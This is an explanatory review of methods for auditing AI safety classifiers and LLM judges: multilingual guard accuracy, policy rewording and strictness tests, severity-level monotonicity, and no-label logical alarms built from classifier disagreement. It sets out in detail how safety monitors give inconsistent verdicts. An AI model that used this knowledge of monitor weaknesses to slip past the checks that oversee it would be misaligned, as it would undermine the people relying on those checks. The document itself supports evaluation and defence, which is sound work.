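Poor translations, like poor paraphrases, can cause false violations. Nobody on Demirkiran and Ernstberger's team reads Swahili or Amharic, so they checked those translations with two LLM judges and by translating the requests back into English. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated 945 translated prompts from another dataset and found notable problems in 11 percent. But translation quality was only weakly correlated with safety, so mistranslation explained little of the gap in safety between languages.

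Comparisons with human labels also suggest that some guard models are worse in less common languages. *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) compared two of them with human annotators on responses to 50 harmful prompts in each language. Qwen Guard matched the annotators on every item in Korean but on only 70 percent in Swahili. For Gemma Guard, the figures were 88 and 64 percent. Each language had its own sample, so some of the difference may be because the Swahili items were harder.

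### Checking whole regions instead of samples

A paraphrase test covers only the paraphrases someone thought to generate. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) tried to prove that a classifier flags every point in a region of harmful content. They trained three classifiers, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, to detect toxic text.

Each classifier first turns a text into a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. Texts with similar meanings tend to lie close together. The last layer then computes a score from the point's coordinates:

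$$f(x) = \sigma(w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d + b)$$

The x's are the coordinates, the w's and b are learned numbers, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 without changing the order. High scores mean toxic. The researchers computed the points for 10,000 known toxic examples and drew a box around them, with a lower limit l and an upper limit u for each coordinate. Because the layer just adds up separate terms, the lowest score in the box is easy to find. It is the score at the corner where every term is as small as possible:

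$$f_{\min} = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{d} \min(w_i l_i,\; w_i u_i) + b\Big)$$

If this score is above the threshold, the classifier flags every point in the box, including points no one has tested. Otherwise, the box contains at least one point that the classifier doesn't flag.

All the boxes failed, and so did sets of smaller boxes around clusters of examples. This result is less informative than it sounds, because some of the toxic examples used to draw the boxes scored between 0.002 and 0.070, far below the thresholds of 0.37 to 0.80. Any box that contains a missed example must fail, so running the classifiers on the 10,000 examples would have revealed the same problem. The boxes also fitted the toxic examples poorly. GPT-2's box had a precision of only 56 percent on new examples, so it enclosed many harmless ones, and Llama's box contained only 23 percent of new toxic examples.

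Kezins and colleagues also tried a probabilistic version, in which they fitted one or more bell-shaped distributions to the toxic points and calculated how much of the fitted distribution lay above the threshold. The result was 90 percent for GPT-2, 80 percent for Llama and 55 percent for BERT. Lowering BERT's threshold from 0.48 to 0.13 raised its result to 100 percent, but on a test set the share of its flags that were correct fell from 93 to 63 percent.

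These percentages describe the fitted distribution, which may not match real text. At the higher threshold, BERT caught 86 of 100 toxic examples in the test set and Llama caught all 100, while the calculated rates were 55 and 80 percent, respectively.

Even a successful proof would cover only the classifier's last layer and the region around known toxic examples. A paraphrase of a toxic message could still land outside that region. When a box fails, the failing point can't be turned back into text, so nobody can read it and decide whether it is harmful. Extending the guarantee to paraphrases would require proving that the earlier layers place every rewording of a toxic message inside the region. Kezins and colleagues leave such an analysis of the whole model as an open problem.

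## Changing the policy: wording, strictness and severity levels

LLM judges and some guard models read a written policy along with the content. A tester can therefore keep the content fixed and change the policy instead of paraphrasing the content. If two policies say the same thing in different words, every item deserves the same verdict under both. If one policy is stricter than another and covers the same risks, it must forbid everything the lenient one forbids. With y for the correct verdict on an item x, the two constraints are

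$$\pi \equiv \pi' \implies y_{\pi}(x) = y_{\pi'}(x) \qquad\qquad y_{\text{lenient}}(x) = \text{unsafe} \implies y_{\text{strict}}(x) = \text{unsafe}$$

where π and π′ are equivalent policies. The first constraint is an invariance and the second a monotonicity.

A judge that ignores the policy passes the first test. It also satisfies the monotonicity constraint, which allows the verdicts under the strict and lenient policies to be the same. To detect such a judge, the tester also has to count how many verdicts change between the two policies.

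### Guard models that partly ignore the policy

Some guard models seem to ignore part of the policy. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) took unsafe items with known rule violations, deleted only the violated rules from the policy, which made "safe" the correct label, and ran the models again. Qwen3-4B, a small general model, switched to "safe" in 64 percent of cases, and in 82 percent when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a guard model trained to apply whatever policy it receives, switched in only 36 percent.

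DynaGuard's result suggests that it relied heavily on a general notion of harm. The comparison between models is rough, though, because an item that a model already missed under the full policy can't switch to "safe", and Qwen3-4B's F1 score of 26.9 under that policy suggests that it made many errors. The test also needs labels showing which rule each item breaks.

Li and colleagues also changed the order of the rules. This is a cleaner invariance test than rewording, because every rule keeps its exact words and the order should matter only if the policy gives earlier rules priority. The four models gave the same verdict in every order for 66 to 89 percent of items. Reordering lowered DynaGuard's accuracy from 81.7 to 74.2 percent and raised the accuracy of GuardReasoner-3B, another guard model, from 60.7 to 67.1 percent.

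The paper doesn't report jitter for these models, so some of the changes may be random. The large standard deviations of the consistency rates add no information beyond the rates themselves, though the paper treats them as a sign that verdicts flip arbitrarily. When each item is either consistent or not, a rate of 79.6 percent always has a standard deviation of about 40 points.

One remedy is to train guard models both on policy edits that change the correct answer and on edits that only reorder or renumber the rules, leaving the answer the same. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) did this in *AdaGuard*. Training only on the second kind could teach a model to ignore the policy.

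### Rewording a policy

Weng and colleagues ran the most thorough test of policy wording. They used 500 records of AI agents' actions, 300 from the ASSEBench dataset and 200 from the R-Judge dataset. Each ASSEBench record has two human labels, one under a strict standard and one under a lenient one. They called a record clear if its two labels agreed and ambiguous if they didn't, and chose 150 of each.

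Their base policy told the judge to answer "unsafe" if the agent did any of six things, such as assisting with illegal activity or sharing user data without authorisation. A language model that wasn't among the judges then rewrote the policy in five ways. Three of them were supposed to preserve its meaning:

- Syntax: switch between active and passive voice, or reorder clauses.
- Synonyms: replace "must not" with "is prohibited from", for example.
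- Exceptions: move an exception from inside a rule to the front.

The fourth softened "must not" to "should avoid", and the fifth described safe behaviour before unsafe behaviour. Both were supposed to change the meaning slightly.

All three annotators had to approve each equivalent rewrite, and their checks included the default verdict in uncertain cases. They also found that 30 percent of the rewrites intended to change the meaning did not change it.

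Four of the judges were small, cheap models, and the fifth, GPT-5.6-sol, was OpenAI's flagship at the time. GPT-5.4-mini judged all 500 records, Gemini 3 Flash gave usable results on 245, and the others judged 200 each. The table shows the excess flip rate for each equivalent rewrite, in percentage points above the judge's jitter.

| Judge | Syntax | Synonyms | Exceptions | All three | Jitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
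| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.3 | −0.6 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 6.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.5 | 1.1 | 6.4 | 3.6 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 9.1 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10.4 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 7.6 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.0 | −1.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 6.3 |

Rewriting the policy's syntax without changing its meaning flipped 10.4 percent of Gemini's verdicts above jitter. The paper's headline gives the maximum for equivalent rewrites as 9.1 percent, which is DeepSeek's figure for moved exceptions. The paper also describes moved exceptions as the worst rewrite for all three judges with significant effects, but syntax was the worst for Gemini.

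The 9.1 figure is probably the more reliable of the two. When Weng and colleagues collected the data again, Gemini's syntax effect fell to 2.1 points, perhaps because Google had updated the model. The effect of moving exceptions hardly changed, at 9.5 points for DeepSeek and 5.7 for Claude Haiku. It was smaller on a third dataset, ATBench, at 4.1 and 4.6 points.

GPT-5.6-sol showed no excess flips, which may mean larger models handle rewording better, but it is only one model. A judge's result on one policy is also a poor guide to its result on another. Under a second policy, based on ASSEBench's risk categories, GPT-5.4-mini's excess rose from 1.1 to 6.1 points, moving it from the lowest of the four small judges to the highest, while Claude Haiku's fell from 3.6 to 0.5. Developers therefore need to run the test on the policy they use.

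Even text unrelated to the rules may affect verdicts. Adding a version number and review notes to the policy changed 43 of 800 verdicts by the four small judges. Jitter could explain many of these changes, but 35 of the 43 went from safe to unsafe. Weng and colleagues suggest that official-looking notes make a policy seem stricter.

### Whether moving an exception preserves the meaning

A flip proves an error only if the two policies are equivalent, and moving an exception can change a policy's meaning. In the paper's example, the original rule is "The agent must not share private information without verified authorization." The rewritten rule begins "When proper authorization has been verified, sharing of private information is acceptable", then defines sharing without authorisation as a violation.

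The original policy bans unauthorised sharing but doesn't make all authorised sharing acceptable. The rewrite does, which could matter if the sharing is harmful for another reason. The rewrite also closely resembles the paper's example of describing safe behaviour first, which starts "The agent handles private information appropriately when it verifies authorization before sharing". Weng and colleagues count the rewrite as equivalent to the original, but say the example may change the default verdict. It is hard to see why only the example would do so.

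The synonym example has a similar problem. It replaces "private information" with "confidential data" and "authorization" with "consent", but a company can authorise the release of customer data without the customers' consent.

The researchers argue that the order of clauses implies no priority, so reordering them should not affect a judge that applies the whole policy. That is reasonable when only the order changes. The annotators approved every rewrite, but this shows only that three careful readers saw no difference.

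Much of the evidence depends on whether moving a policy's exceptions leaves its meaning unchanged. DeepSeek changed about 14 percent of its verdicts when exceptions moved, including jitter. If all those rewrites were equivalent, at least 7 percent of the verdicts in that comparison were wrong. Neither of the other two effects is distinguishable from zero for DeepSeek, and only the syntax effect is for Claude Haiku. The finding matters to policy authors either way, because they would probably treat the two versions as interchangeable and get different verdicts from them.

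A flip can also correct an error. In one of the paper's examples, an agent correctly refused a clearly illegal request. The judge called this unsafe in all three runs with the original policy, but safe after the rewrite moved the exception. Weng and colleagues present the flip as a failure caused by the rewrite, but the original verdict was probably wrong, because a correct refusal should be judged safe.

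### Switching from a strict policy to a lenient one

For the strictness test, the researchers wrote a strict and a lenient version of the base policy with the same six categories. Each judge applied both versions to 200 ASSEBench records. The last two columns show the shares of clear and of ambiguous records on which the verdict changed. The paper doesn't give these figures for GPT-5.6-sol.

| Judge | Unsafe to safe | Safe to unsafe | Clear records changed | Ambiguous records changed |
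|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 122 | 1 | 58.7% | 70.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64 | 0 | 31.3% | 34.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 141 | 0 | 68.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70 | 0 | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 118 | 0 | not given | not given |

Only one of the 516 changes was in the wrong direction. The repeat test, the third dataset and the second policy produced another 961 changes, all in the expected direction. This is strong evidence that the judges respond to how strict a policy is.

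This result is weaker evidence that the judges apply the policy well. The judge is instructed to answer "unsafe" when in doubt under the strict version and to lean towards "safe" under the lenient one. A judge could therefore get a perfect result, with 200 changes in the right direction, by ignoring the record and always answering "unsafe" to the strict version and "safe" to the lenient one.

Compared with the human labels, the judges seem to overreact to changes in policy. People gave each clear record the same label under both of ASSEBench's standards, yet the four small judges changed their verdicts on 30 to 68 percent of these records. They changed their verdicts on only slightly more of the ambiguous records, where people's labels differed between the standards. If ASSEBench's labels applied to the new policies, the judges would have made at least 282 errors on 600 pairs of verdicts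 about clear records. The labels don't carry over exactly because the new policies are worded differently, but the judges still seem to respond more to a policy's tone than to whether a case is borderline.

Writing one policy that is strictly more lenient than another is also difficult. In the paper's example, the strict rule allows an agent to share user data if the user has explicitly authorised that exact recipient. The lenient rule forbids sharing that causes significant harm, apparently even when the user authorised it. An authorised but harmful disclosure could therefore be safe under the strict rule and unsafe under the lenient one, and a classifier whose judgment changed in this "wrong" direction would be correct.

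In Weng and colleagues' tests of small judges, switching the policy from strict to lenient changed between 3 and 20 times as many verdicts as each judge's worst equivalent rewrite, after subtracting jitter. These results don't support their conclusion that judges react to real changes in strictness and to meaningless rewrites "with comparable strength". The conclusion fits better for small changes in meaning. For Claude Haiku, softening "must not" to "should avoid" changed verdicts 4.9 points more often than jitter did, less than the 6.4 points for moving an exception without changing the policy's meaning.

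### The Policy Invariance Score

The researchers combine their results into a Policy Invariance Score, where 1 is perfect:

$$\text{PIS} = \max\big(0,\; 1 - S\,[\,0.4\,\Delta + 0.3\,(1-R) + 0.3\,U\,]\big), \qquad S = 5$$

Δ is the excess flip rate for equivalent rewrites, with negative values set to zero. R is the share of strict-to-lenient changes that go in the expected direction. U is the share of all flips under the five rewrites that are "unreasonable", meaning they occur on clear records under equivalent rewrites. Scores of at least 0.8 count as robust, and scores below 0.4 as unreliable.

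The weakest part is U, because it measures where the flips occur, not how many there are. If a judge flipped only once in the whole test, on a clear record under an equivalent rewrite, U would be 100 percent and the score would be zero. A judge that flipped hundreds of times could score much higher if most of its flips were on ambiguous records.

Random flips also produce a high U. Three of the five rewrites are equivalent, so if flips were spread evenly, 60 percent would come from those three. For Claude Haiku, DeepSeek and GPT-5.6-sol, two-thirds of the ASSEBench records were clear, which gives an expected U of 40 percent (0.6 × 2/3). The next table compares the expected and actual U, and shows what the score would be if S were 1.

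| Judge | U if flips were evenly spread | Actual U | Score (S = 5) | Score (S = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 30% | 18% | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40% | 31% | 0.47 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 40% | 43% | 0.28 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45% | 29% | 0.03 to 0.41 | 0.81 to 0.88 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 40% | 31% | 0.54 | 0.91 |

Only DeepSeek has a higher U than noise would produce if the flips were spread evenly across records. Real noise probably affects ambiguous records more often, which would lower the expected U, so rewording may still have had an effect. But U can't separate that effect from noise. GPT-5.6-sol flipped no more often after a rewrite than when it ran the same prompt again, yet it lost 0.46 points and got the label "fragile" entirely because of U.

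The paper also reports the excess flip rate on clear records alone, which is a better measure. It was 2.7 points for GPT-5.4-mini, 3.3 for Claude Haiku, 3.7 for DeepSeek and 6.5 for Gemini, all distinguishable from zero. If the rewrites are equivalent, the small judges seem to change some verdicts on clear cases because of the wording.

U also accounts for about 90 percent of the points that GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku and DeepSeek lost. DeepSeek lost 0.65 points to U and only 0.07 to the term for excess flips. The paper attributes most of DeepSeek's loss to moved exceptions, but these lower the score mainly because they also raise U.

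The scale, S, has an even larger effect on how the scores look. Weng and colleagues chose S = 5 so that the worst score would be near zero (0.03), and they report that the judges differ by more than a factor of 20. With S = 1, the best and worst scores would be 0.94 and 0.81, and every judge would count as robust. The researchers correctly note that S doesn't affect the ranking, but it determines the factor of 20 and the robustness labels.

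The ranking isn't stable either. DeepSeek's score rose from 0.28 to 0.48 when the researchers collected the data again, and to 0.66 under the second policy, where it ranked first. Its excess flip rate under that policy was slightly higher than before (4.3 points against 3.5), but its U fell from 43 to 17 percent. Claude Haiku had by far the lowest excess under the second policy, 0.5 points, but scored only 0.57.

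The researchers say the weights reflect their own judgment. They publish each component separately in a "Judge Card", along with the jitter and the number of unreadable verdicts. The components are much more useful than the combined score.

### Severity levels

Some classifiers rate how severe a harm is, which gives another set of ordered judgments. An operator can then make its policy stricter by acting on lower severity levels. For example, a forum for adults might remove only level 2 sexual content, while a children's site might also remove level 1.

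LionGuard 2, which Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *LIONGUARD 2*, built for the Singapore government, has two levels in four of its six categories. Discriminatory statements are level 1 and hate speech is level 2. For each of these categories, the model gives one score for "level 1 or higher" and another for "level 2". Anything at level 2 is also at level 1 or higher, so the scores must satisfy

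$$p_2 \le p_1$$

The constraint holds only because the words "or higher" make the first score cover level 2 as well as level 1. In the misconduct category, level 1 is behaviour that isn't socially acceptable and level 2 is illegal behaviour. Many people accept some illegal acts, such as jaywalking, so an act can fit the level 2 description without fitting the level 1 description.

Tan and colleagues state this constraint, but the formula for the two scores doesn't enforce it. The model computes each score with its own weights and maps it to the range from 0 to 1, so it could give 0.45 for level 1 or higher and 0.55 for level 2. Training on labels that follow the order should make this uncommon, but the paper doesn't report how often it happens.

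LionGuard 2 produces its overall verdict separately from its category scores, so the two can contradict each other. The LionGuard 2 paper reports that, of 43,075 texts, 0.70 percent (about 300) had a category flag but an overall verdict of "safe". It concludes that no harmful text escapes because of the mismatch, but an application that reads only the overall verdict would let those texts through. Another 4.19 percent had an overall verdict of "unsafe" but no category flag, which is a contradiction only if the six categories cover every kind of harm.

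Other designs make a violation impossible. The guard models in *SafeAtlas-VL* compute a single risk value for each item and compare it with four thresholds that separate five levels. The model learns the first threshold directly and gets each of the others by adding a positive number to the previous one:

$$\beta_k = \beta_{k-1} + \log(1 + e^{\alpha_k})$$

The α's are learned numbers. The logarithm is always positive, so the thresholds are always in order, and the probability of exceeding a higher level can't be greater than the probability of exceeding a lower one. The violation rate is therefore zero even if the model's risk estimates are poor.

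Only human judgments can show whether the levels themselves are in the right order. When annotators compared pairs of items from adjacent levels in *SafeAtlas-VL*, they agreed with the order in 61.8 percent of cases, saw no difference in 22.4 percent and reversed the order in 15.8 percent. When the items were at least two levels apart, they reversed the order in only 5.8 percent.

One reason for the reversals may be that the levels for requests and responses reflect how far three guard models agreed, and so partly measure how obvious the harm is. A mild insult that all three models flag would go in the top level, while a dangerous request that one of them misses would go lower.

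*FlexGuard* also makes its verdicts monotone by construction, meaning that a stricter policy flags everything a looser one does. It gives each item one score from 0 to 100 and flags it at 20 under a strict policy, 40 under a moderate one and 60 under a loose one.

The paper reports "cross-strictness inconsistency" in other classifiers, by which it means differences in accuracy between policies. One guard model's F1 score for prompts was 19.2 percent lower under its worst policy than under its best. Such a drop can occur without any violation of logical consistency. F1 also tends to fall when unsafe items are rarer, and they made up half of the test set under the strict policy but only a quarter under the loose one. If a classifier caught 90 percent of unsafe items and wrongly flagged 10 percent of safe ones under every policy, its F1 would drop from 90 under the strict policy to 82 under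 the loose one.

### Measuring monotonicity violations

A direct measure is the monotonicity violation rate, the share of items flagged under the lenient policy that the classifier passes under the strict one:

$$\text{MVR} = \frac{\text{unsafe under lenient, safe under strict}}{\text{unsafe under lenient}}$$

For severity levels, it is the share of items flagged at level 2 that the classifier doesn't flag at level 1 or higher.

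Suppose a judge screens 1,000 messages under both policies.

| | Unsafe under strict | Safe under strict |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe under lenient | 90 | 10 |
| Safe under lenient | 200 | 700 |

Ten of the 100 messages flagged under the lenient policy are violations, so the monotonicity violation rate is 10 percent. The same results look much better by other measures, since the violations are only 1 percent of all messages and 95 percent of the changed verdicts (200 of 210) went in the expected direction. If the lenient policy really is more lenient, the judge made at least 10 errors.

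Weng and colleagues report the share of changes in the expected direction, but not how many records each judge flagged under the lenient policy. GPT-5.4-mini flagged at most 78 of its 200 records under that policy, because 122 had changed to "safe", so its one violation is a rate of at least 1.3 percent. The other four judges had no violations, but DeepSeek flagged at most 59 records under the lenient policy. Even with no violations in 59 cases, its true rate could be as high as about 5 percent.

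The measure's name comes from a neighbouring field. In *Relevant Is Not Warranted*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLM judges can tell how strongly a cited source supports a claim. If a source says that a drug "may help", the claim that it "will help" should get a lower support score than the claim that it "may help". Four judges broke this rule in 47.2 percent of comparisons with an ordinary prompt, and in 24.5 percent when explicitly asked about the strength of the claim.

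Those rates aren't comparable with the one defined here, because Wang and colleagues count ties as violations. This suits their test, where the stronger claim always deserves less support. But a tie is often correct in a strictness test, since a seriously harmful message should be labelled unsafe under both policies.

Nobody seems to have published this rate for a safety classifier's severity levels. LionGuard 2 would be an easy place to start, because its weights are public and the test needs no labels.

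A simple way to get a valid pair of policies is to write a list of independent bans and delete some of them. The full list then forbids everything the shorter one does, the tone stays the same, and annotators don't need to compare the wording.

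## Bounding accuracy from how classifiers agree and disagree

The tests so far compare verdicts from a single classifier. An operator who runs several classifiers on the same items can also compare their verdicts with each other, without needing paraphrases or rewritten policies. This assumes only that each item has one correct label. If two classifiers disagree about any item, they can't both be perfect. If they agree on every item, they must be equally accurate, but that accuracy could be anything from 0 to 100 percent.

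*Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a typical case, in which Llama Guard and a judge based on a DeepSeek model checked the same 400 chatbot responses. Both called 36 unsafe and 325 safe. Llama Guard alone flagged 26, and the DeepSeek judge alone flagged 13. As with pairs of paraphrases, one verdict in each of these 39 disagreements must be wrong. At least 39 of the 800 verdicts are therefore wrong, so the classifiers' average accuracy is at most 95.1 percent.

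The counts don't show which classifier made each error. The paper treats Llama Guard as the reference, which gives the DeepSeek judge a miss rate of 41.9 percent (26 of 62). With the DeepSeek judge as the reference, Llama Guard's miss rate would be 26.5 percent (13 of 49). The counts also don't show whether the errors were false alarms or misses. The proven errors would all be false alarms if all 39 disputed responses were safe, and all misses if those responses were unsafe.

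### Counting the possible evaluations

*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) turns this kind of reasoning into a general method. The method lists every way a classifier could have performed on a test, then rules out those that conflict with the classifier's outputs.

Suppose a guard model labels ten messages and calls four unsafe and six safe. Nobody knows the correct labels. Three unknown numbers describe its performance: how many messages are really unsafe (U), how many of those it labelled correctly (c_u), and how many safe messages it labelled correctly (c_s). Before anyone looks at the outputs, c_u can be anything from 0 to U, and c_s anything from 0 to 10 − U. For a test of Q items, the number of possible evaluations is

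$$\frac{(Q+1)(Q+2)(Q+3)}{6} = \frac{11 \times 12 \times 13}{6} = 286$$

The outputs then impose two inequalities. The model called only four messages unsafe, so it can't have been right about more than four unsafe messages, and it can't have been right about more than six safe ones:

$$c_u \le 4 \qquad\qquad c_s \le 6$$

These leave 210 evaluations. (One passage of the paper prints 285 and 235 for these two counts, but 286 and 210, which it gives elsewhere, are correct.)

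An equality removes most of the rest. Every wrong "safe" verdict is an unsafe message that the model missed. It gave six "safe" verdicts, so it missed 6 − c_s unsafe messages. The unsafe messages it caught and the ones it missed must add up to U:

$$U = c_u + (6 - c_s)$$

Once c_u and c_s are known, U is fixed. There are five possible values of c_u and seven of c_s, so 35 evaluations remain.

For example, the inequalities allow a case with seven unsafe messages in which the model labels three of them and one safe message correctly. But if only one of the model's six "safe" verdicts was right, it gave the other five to unsafe messages, so it could have caught only two unsafe messages, not three.

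The 35 remaining evaluations still include one in which the model got everything right (U = 4) and one in which it got everything wrong (U = 6), so a single classifier's counts put no limit on its accuracy. They do tie its errors to the number of unsafe messages. The equality can be rewritten as

$$\text{misses} - \text{false alarms} = U - \text{messages flagged}$$

If the operator learns from another source that seven of the ten messages were unsafe, the model must have missed at least three of them.

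### An alarm that needs no correct labels

The unknown U is the same for a second classifier, which makes an alarm possible. The user chooses a minimum accuracy that every classifier must reach on every label, such as more than 50 percent on both unsafe and safe messages. A program checks each possible value of U to see whether both classifiers could meet this requirement. If no value of U allows both to meet it, at least one of them falls short.

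Corrada-Emmanuel's open-source software for this, NTQR, includes an example in *Logical Alarms for Misaligned Classifiers* in which two classifiers label ten items. One gives the first label to two items and the other gives it to eight. Suppose the items are messages and the first label means "unsafe". The first classifier can catch more than half of the unsafe messages only if there are at most three. The second can pass more than half of the safe messages only if at most three are safe, which means at least seven are unsafe. These conditions can't both hold, so the alarm fires. If the second classifier had flagged three messages instead of eight, the alarm would not have fired, because both classifiers could meet the requirement if, say, two messages were unsafe.

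There is a shortcut for finding where the alarm fires. A classifier can't be right about a label more often than it gives that label. If both classifiers are right on at least a share x of the items with each label, then x times the number of those items can't exceed the smaller of the two classifiers' counts for that label. Adding this up over all labels gives

$$x \le \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{\text{labels}} \min(\text{count from classifier 1},\; \text{count from classifier 2})$$

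With only two labels, the right-hand side is 1 minus the difference between the classifiers' flag rates. A 50 percent requirement therefore triggers the alarm only when those rates differ by about 50 percentage points or more. This is a serious weakness where harm is rare, because two guard models that each flag 3 percent of messages would never trigger the alarm, even if they never flagged the same message.

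### The alarm on real judges

Corrada-Emmanuel's main example uses 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, a benchmark in which a judge reads two chatbots' answers and chooses answer a, answer b or a tie. The judges were GPT-4 and a panel of the benchmark's authors. The panel chose answer a 5 times, answer b 10 times and a tie 10 times. GPT-4's totals were 4, 18 and 3.

With 25 items and three labels, there are 351 possible sets of totals for the correct labels, and the program has to check them all. For example, if the correct labels were 8 a's, 9 b's and 8 ties, GPT-4 could be right about at most three of the eight ties, because it labeled only three items as ties. It would therefore fail a 50 percent accuracy requirement for ties.

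The printed totals don't support the paper's claim that the alarm fires for any required accuracy above about 46 percent. Suppose the correct labels were 6 a's, 15 b's and 4 ties.

| | a | b | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 6 | 15 | 4 |
| Most the authors' panel could get right | 5 | 10 | 4 |
| Most GPT-4 could get right | 4 | 15 | 3 |

Both judges could then be right on at least two-thirds of the items with each label. The shortcut gives a limit of 17/25, or 68 percent, but the best result possible with whole numbers of items is the 67 percent in the table. The alarm therefore fires only for requirements above about 67 percent, so a 50 percent requirement wouldn't trigger it. The paper's list of individual grades gives slightly different totals for GPT-4 (5, 18 and 2), but these lead to the same 67 percent.

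Even the correct limit is loose. Measured against the votes of human experts, GPT-4 was right on only about 14 percent of ties.

The alarm did fire at 50 percent in an earlier experiment. In *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj, 2024), three models checked 281 answers that a fourth model had given to arithmetic problems. Claude Haiku marked 146 answers as incorrect, Mistral Large 27 and GPT-4 Turbo 234. Only the Mistral and GPT-4 pair triggered the alarm. Their totals differ by 207, so they couldn't both have been more than 26 percent accurate on both the correct and the incorrect answers.

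The correct labels, which were available here, show that Mistral and GPT-4 both failed the requirement. Mistral caught 26 of the 237 incorrect answers (11 percent), and GPT-4 accepted 21 of the 44 correct ones (48 percent). Claude met the requirement on both labels. But the alarm depends only on the totals, so it would also have fired if GPT-4 had made the same 234 rejections without any mistakes.

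### What the alarm leaves open

The alarm doesn't identify which classifier or which label is at fault. In the ten-message example, if two messages are unsafe, the classifier that flagged two may be perfect and the other fails. If eight are unsafe, the reverse holds. For any single label, some set of correct answers would make both classifiers right on every message with that label. The accuracy requirement can be impossible to meet only when it applies to all the labels at once.

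The test itself may also be at fault. The alarm proves only that no set of correct labels exists under which every classifier meets the requirement. In *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) points out that there may be no single set of correct labels to begin with. Guard models, for example, can define a category such as self-harm differently, so an operator should check that the classifiers apply the same policy before concluding that one is faulty.

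Corrada-Emmanuel also suggests applying the method to human labelers. MT-Bench's human experts agreed about 80 percent of the time, and it is hard to know whether that is good enough. The same calculation would use their disagreements to set an upper limit on how accurate they could all be. A dataset's creators could publish this limit with the labels.

The lack of an alarm is only weak evidence that the classifiers are accurate. If two classifiers make the same mistakes, their totals match and the alarm can't fire. Operators can make the alarm more likely to detect errors by adding classifiers that are likely to fail in different ways. They can also narrow the range of U. If an audit shows that between 1 and 5 percent of messages are unsafe, the program can ignore values of U outside that range, and a pair of classifiers that passed the full check may fail the narrower one.

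Comparing verdicts item by item also makes the method more sensitive. Two judges could each choose option a on ten items and a tie on ten others but never agree. Their totals would match, even though at most one of them could be right on each item. In the comparison of Llama Guard with the DeepSeek judge, the totals of 62 and 49 prove at least 13 errors, while the individual verdicts prove at least 39.

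This requires a much larger calculation. NTQR's *The Possible and Consistent Evaluation Sets* counts about 15 quintillion joint evaluations for three classifiers, three labels and 20 items, even with the number of correct labels of each kind fixed. NTQR's *Logic tools to make your AI safer* describes a faster approach for the alarms, which uses linear programming to find the limits without listing every case. The same page says the package is for research and education only and complements other safety tools.

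### Estimates from independent errors

An operator usually wants to know how accurate each classifier is. The logic alone rarely gives a useful answer, so the operator also needs assumptions about how errors occur.

The simplest assumption is that errors are independent, so that one guard model's missing an unsafe message makes it no more likely that another will miss it too. With three guard models, the share of messages that all three flag is then

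$$P(\text{all flag}) = \pi\, s_1 s_2 s_3 + (1-\pi)\, f_1 f_2 f_3$$

where π is the share of messages that are unsafe, each s is the share of unsafe messages that a model catches, and each f is the share of safe messages that it wrongly flags. There is a similar equation for each of the other seven patterns of votes. Because the eight shares add up to 1, they provide seven independent equations for seven unknowns.

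Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues give the exact solution, which always has two answers that mirror each other. If one answer is that 10 percent of messages are unsafe and the three classifiers are good, the other is that 90 percent are unsafe and the classifiers are nearly always wrong. Someone has to choose between them, usually by assuming that the classifiers do better than chance.

An impossible result from the formula can also be a sign that its independence assumption is false. For the three models that checked arithmetic, the formula requires the square root of a negative number, so exact independence doesn't fit those counts. But with only 281 answers, chance could produce such a result even if the models had no tendency to share errors, so an operator should treat it as weak evidence against independence.

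### Adding constraints between categories

*Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) combined agreement between classifiers with the constraints between categories described earlier. Each classifier decided whether a noun phrase belonged to a category such as bird, city or lake. The constraints were rules such as "nothing is both a city and an animal" and "every bird is an animal".

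The method has two sets of unknowns: the correct label of each item in each category, and one error rate for each classifier in each category. It connects them to the classifiers' outputs through rules:

- If a classifier isn't making an error, the correct label matches its output. If it is making an error, the correct label is the opposite.
- The correct label matches the output. This rule can have a low weight, and it expresses the assumption that most classifiers beat chance. It rules out the mirror-image answer.
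- If two categories exclude each other and an item belongs to one, a classifier that puts it in the other is making an error.
- If one category implies another and an item belongs to the narrower one, a classifier that leaves it out of the broader one is making an error.

The rules don't have to hold exactly. Every label and error rate is a number from 0 to 1, and each rule carries a penalty for how badly those numbers break it. For the implication from graphic violence to violence, the penalty would be

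$$\text{penalty} = \max(0,\; t - s - e)$$

where t is the estimated truth of "graphic violence" for an image, s is the classifier's score for violence, and e is its estimated error rate for violence. With t = 0.9, s = 0.2 and e = 0.1, the penalty is 0.6. The method can reduce it by deciding that the image is probably not graphic, or by raising the classifier's error rate. A higher error rate affects the penalties for every other image too, and a lower t conflicts with any classifier that flagged the image as graphic. The program chooses all the unknowns together to make the weighted total of the penalties as small as possible.

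Platanios and colleagues tested this on two sets of categories. One had seven mutually exclusive categories, and the other had eleven categories related by both exclusions and implications. Both tests used 553,940 noun phrases and six classifiers. The researchers used correct labels only to check the estimates.

The estimated error rates differed from the true ones by a total of 0.152 on the first set and 0.180 on the second. The paper calls these figures mean deviations but defines them as sums, so they come to about 2.5 and 3 percentage points per classifier. The best competing methods were off by about 3.8 and 4.9 points.

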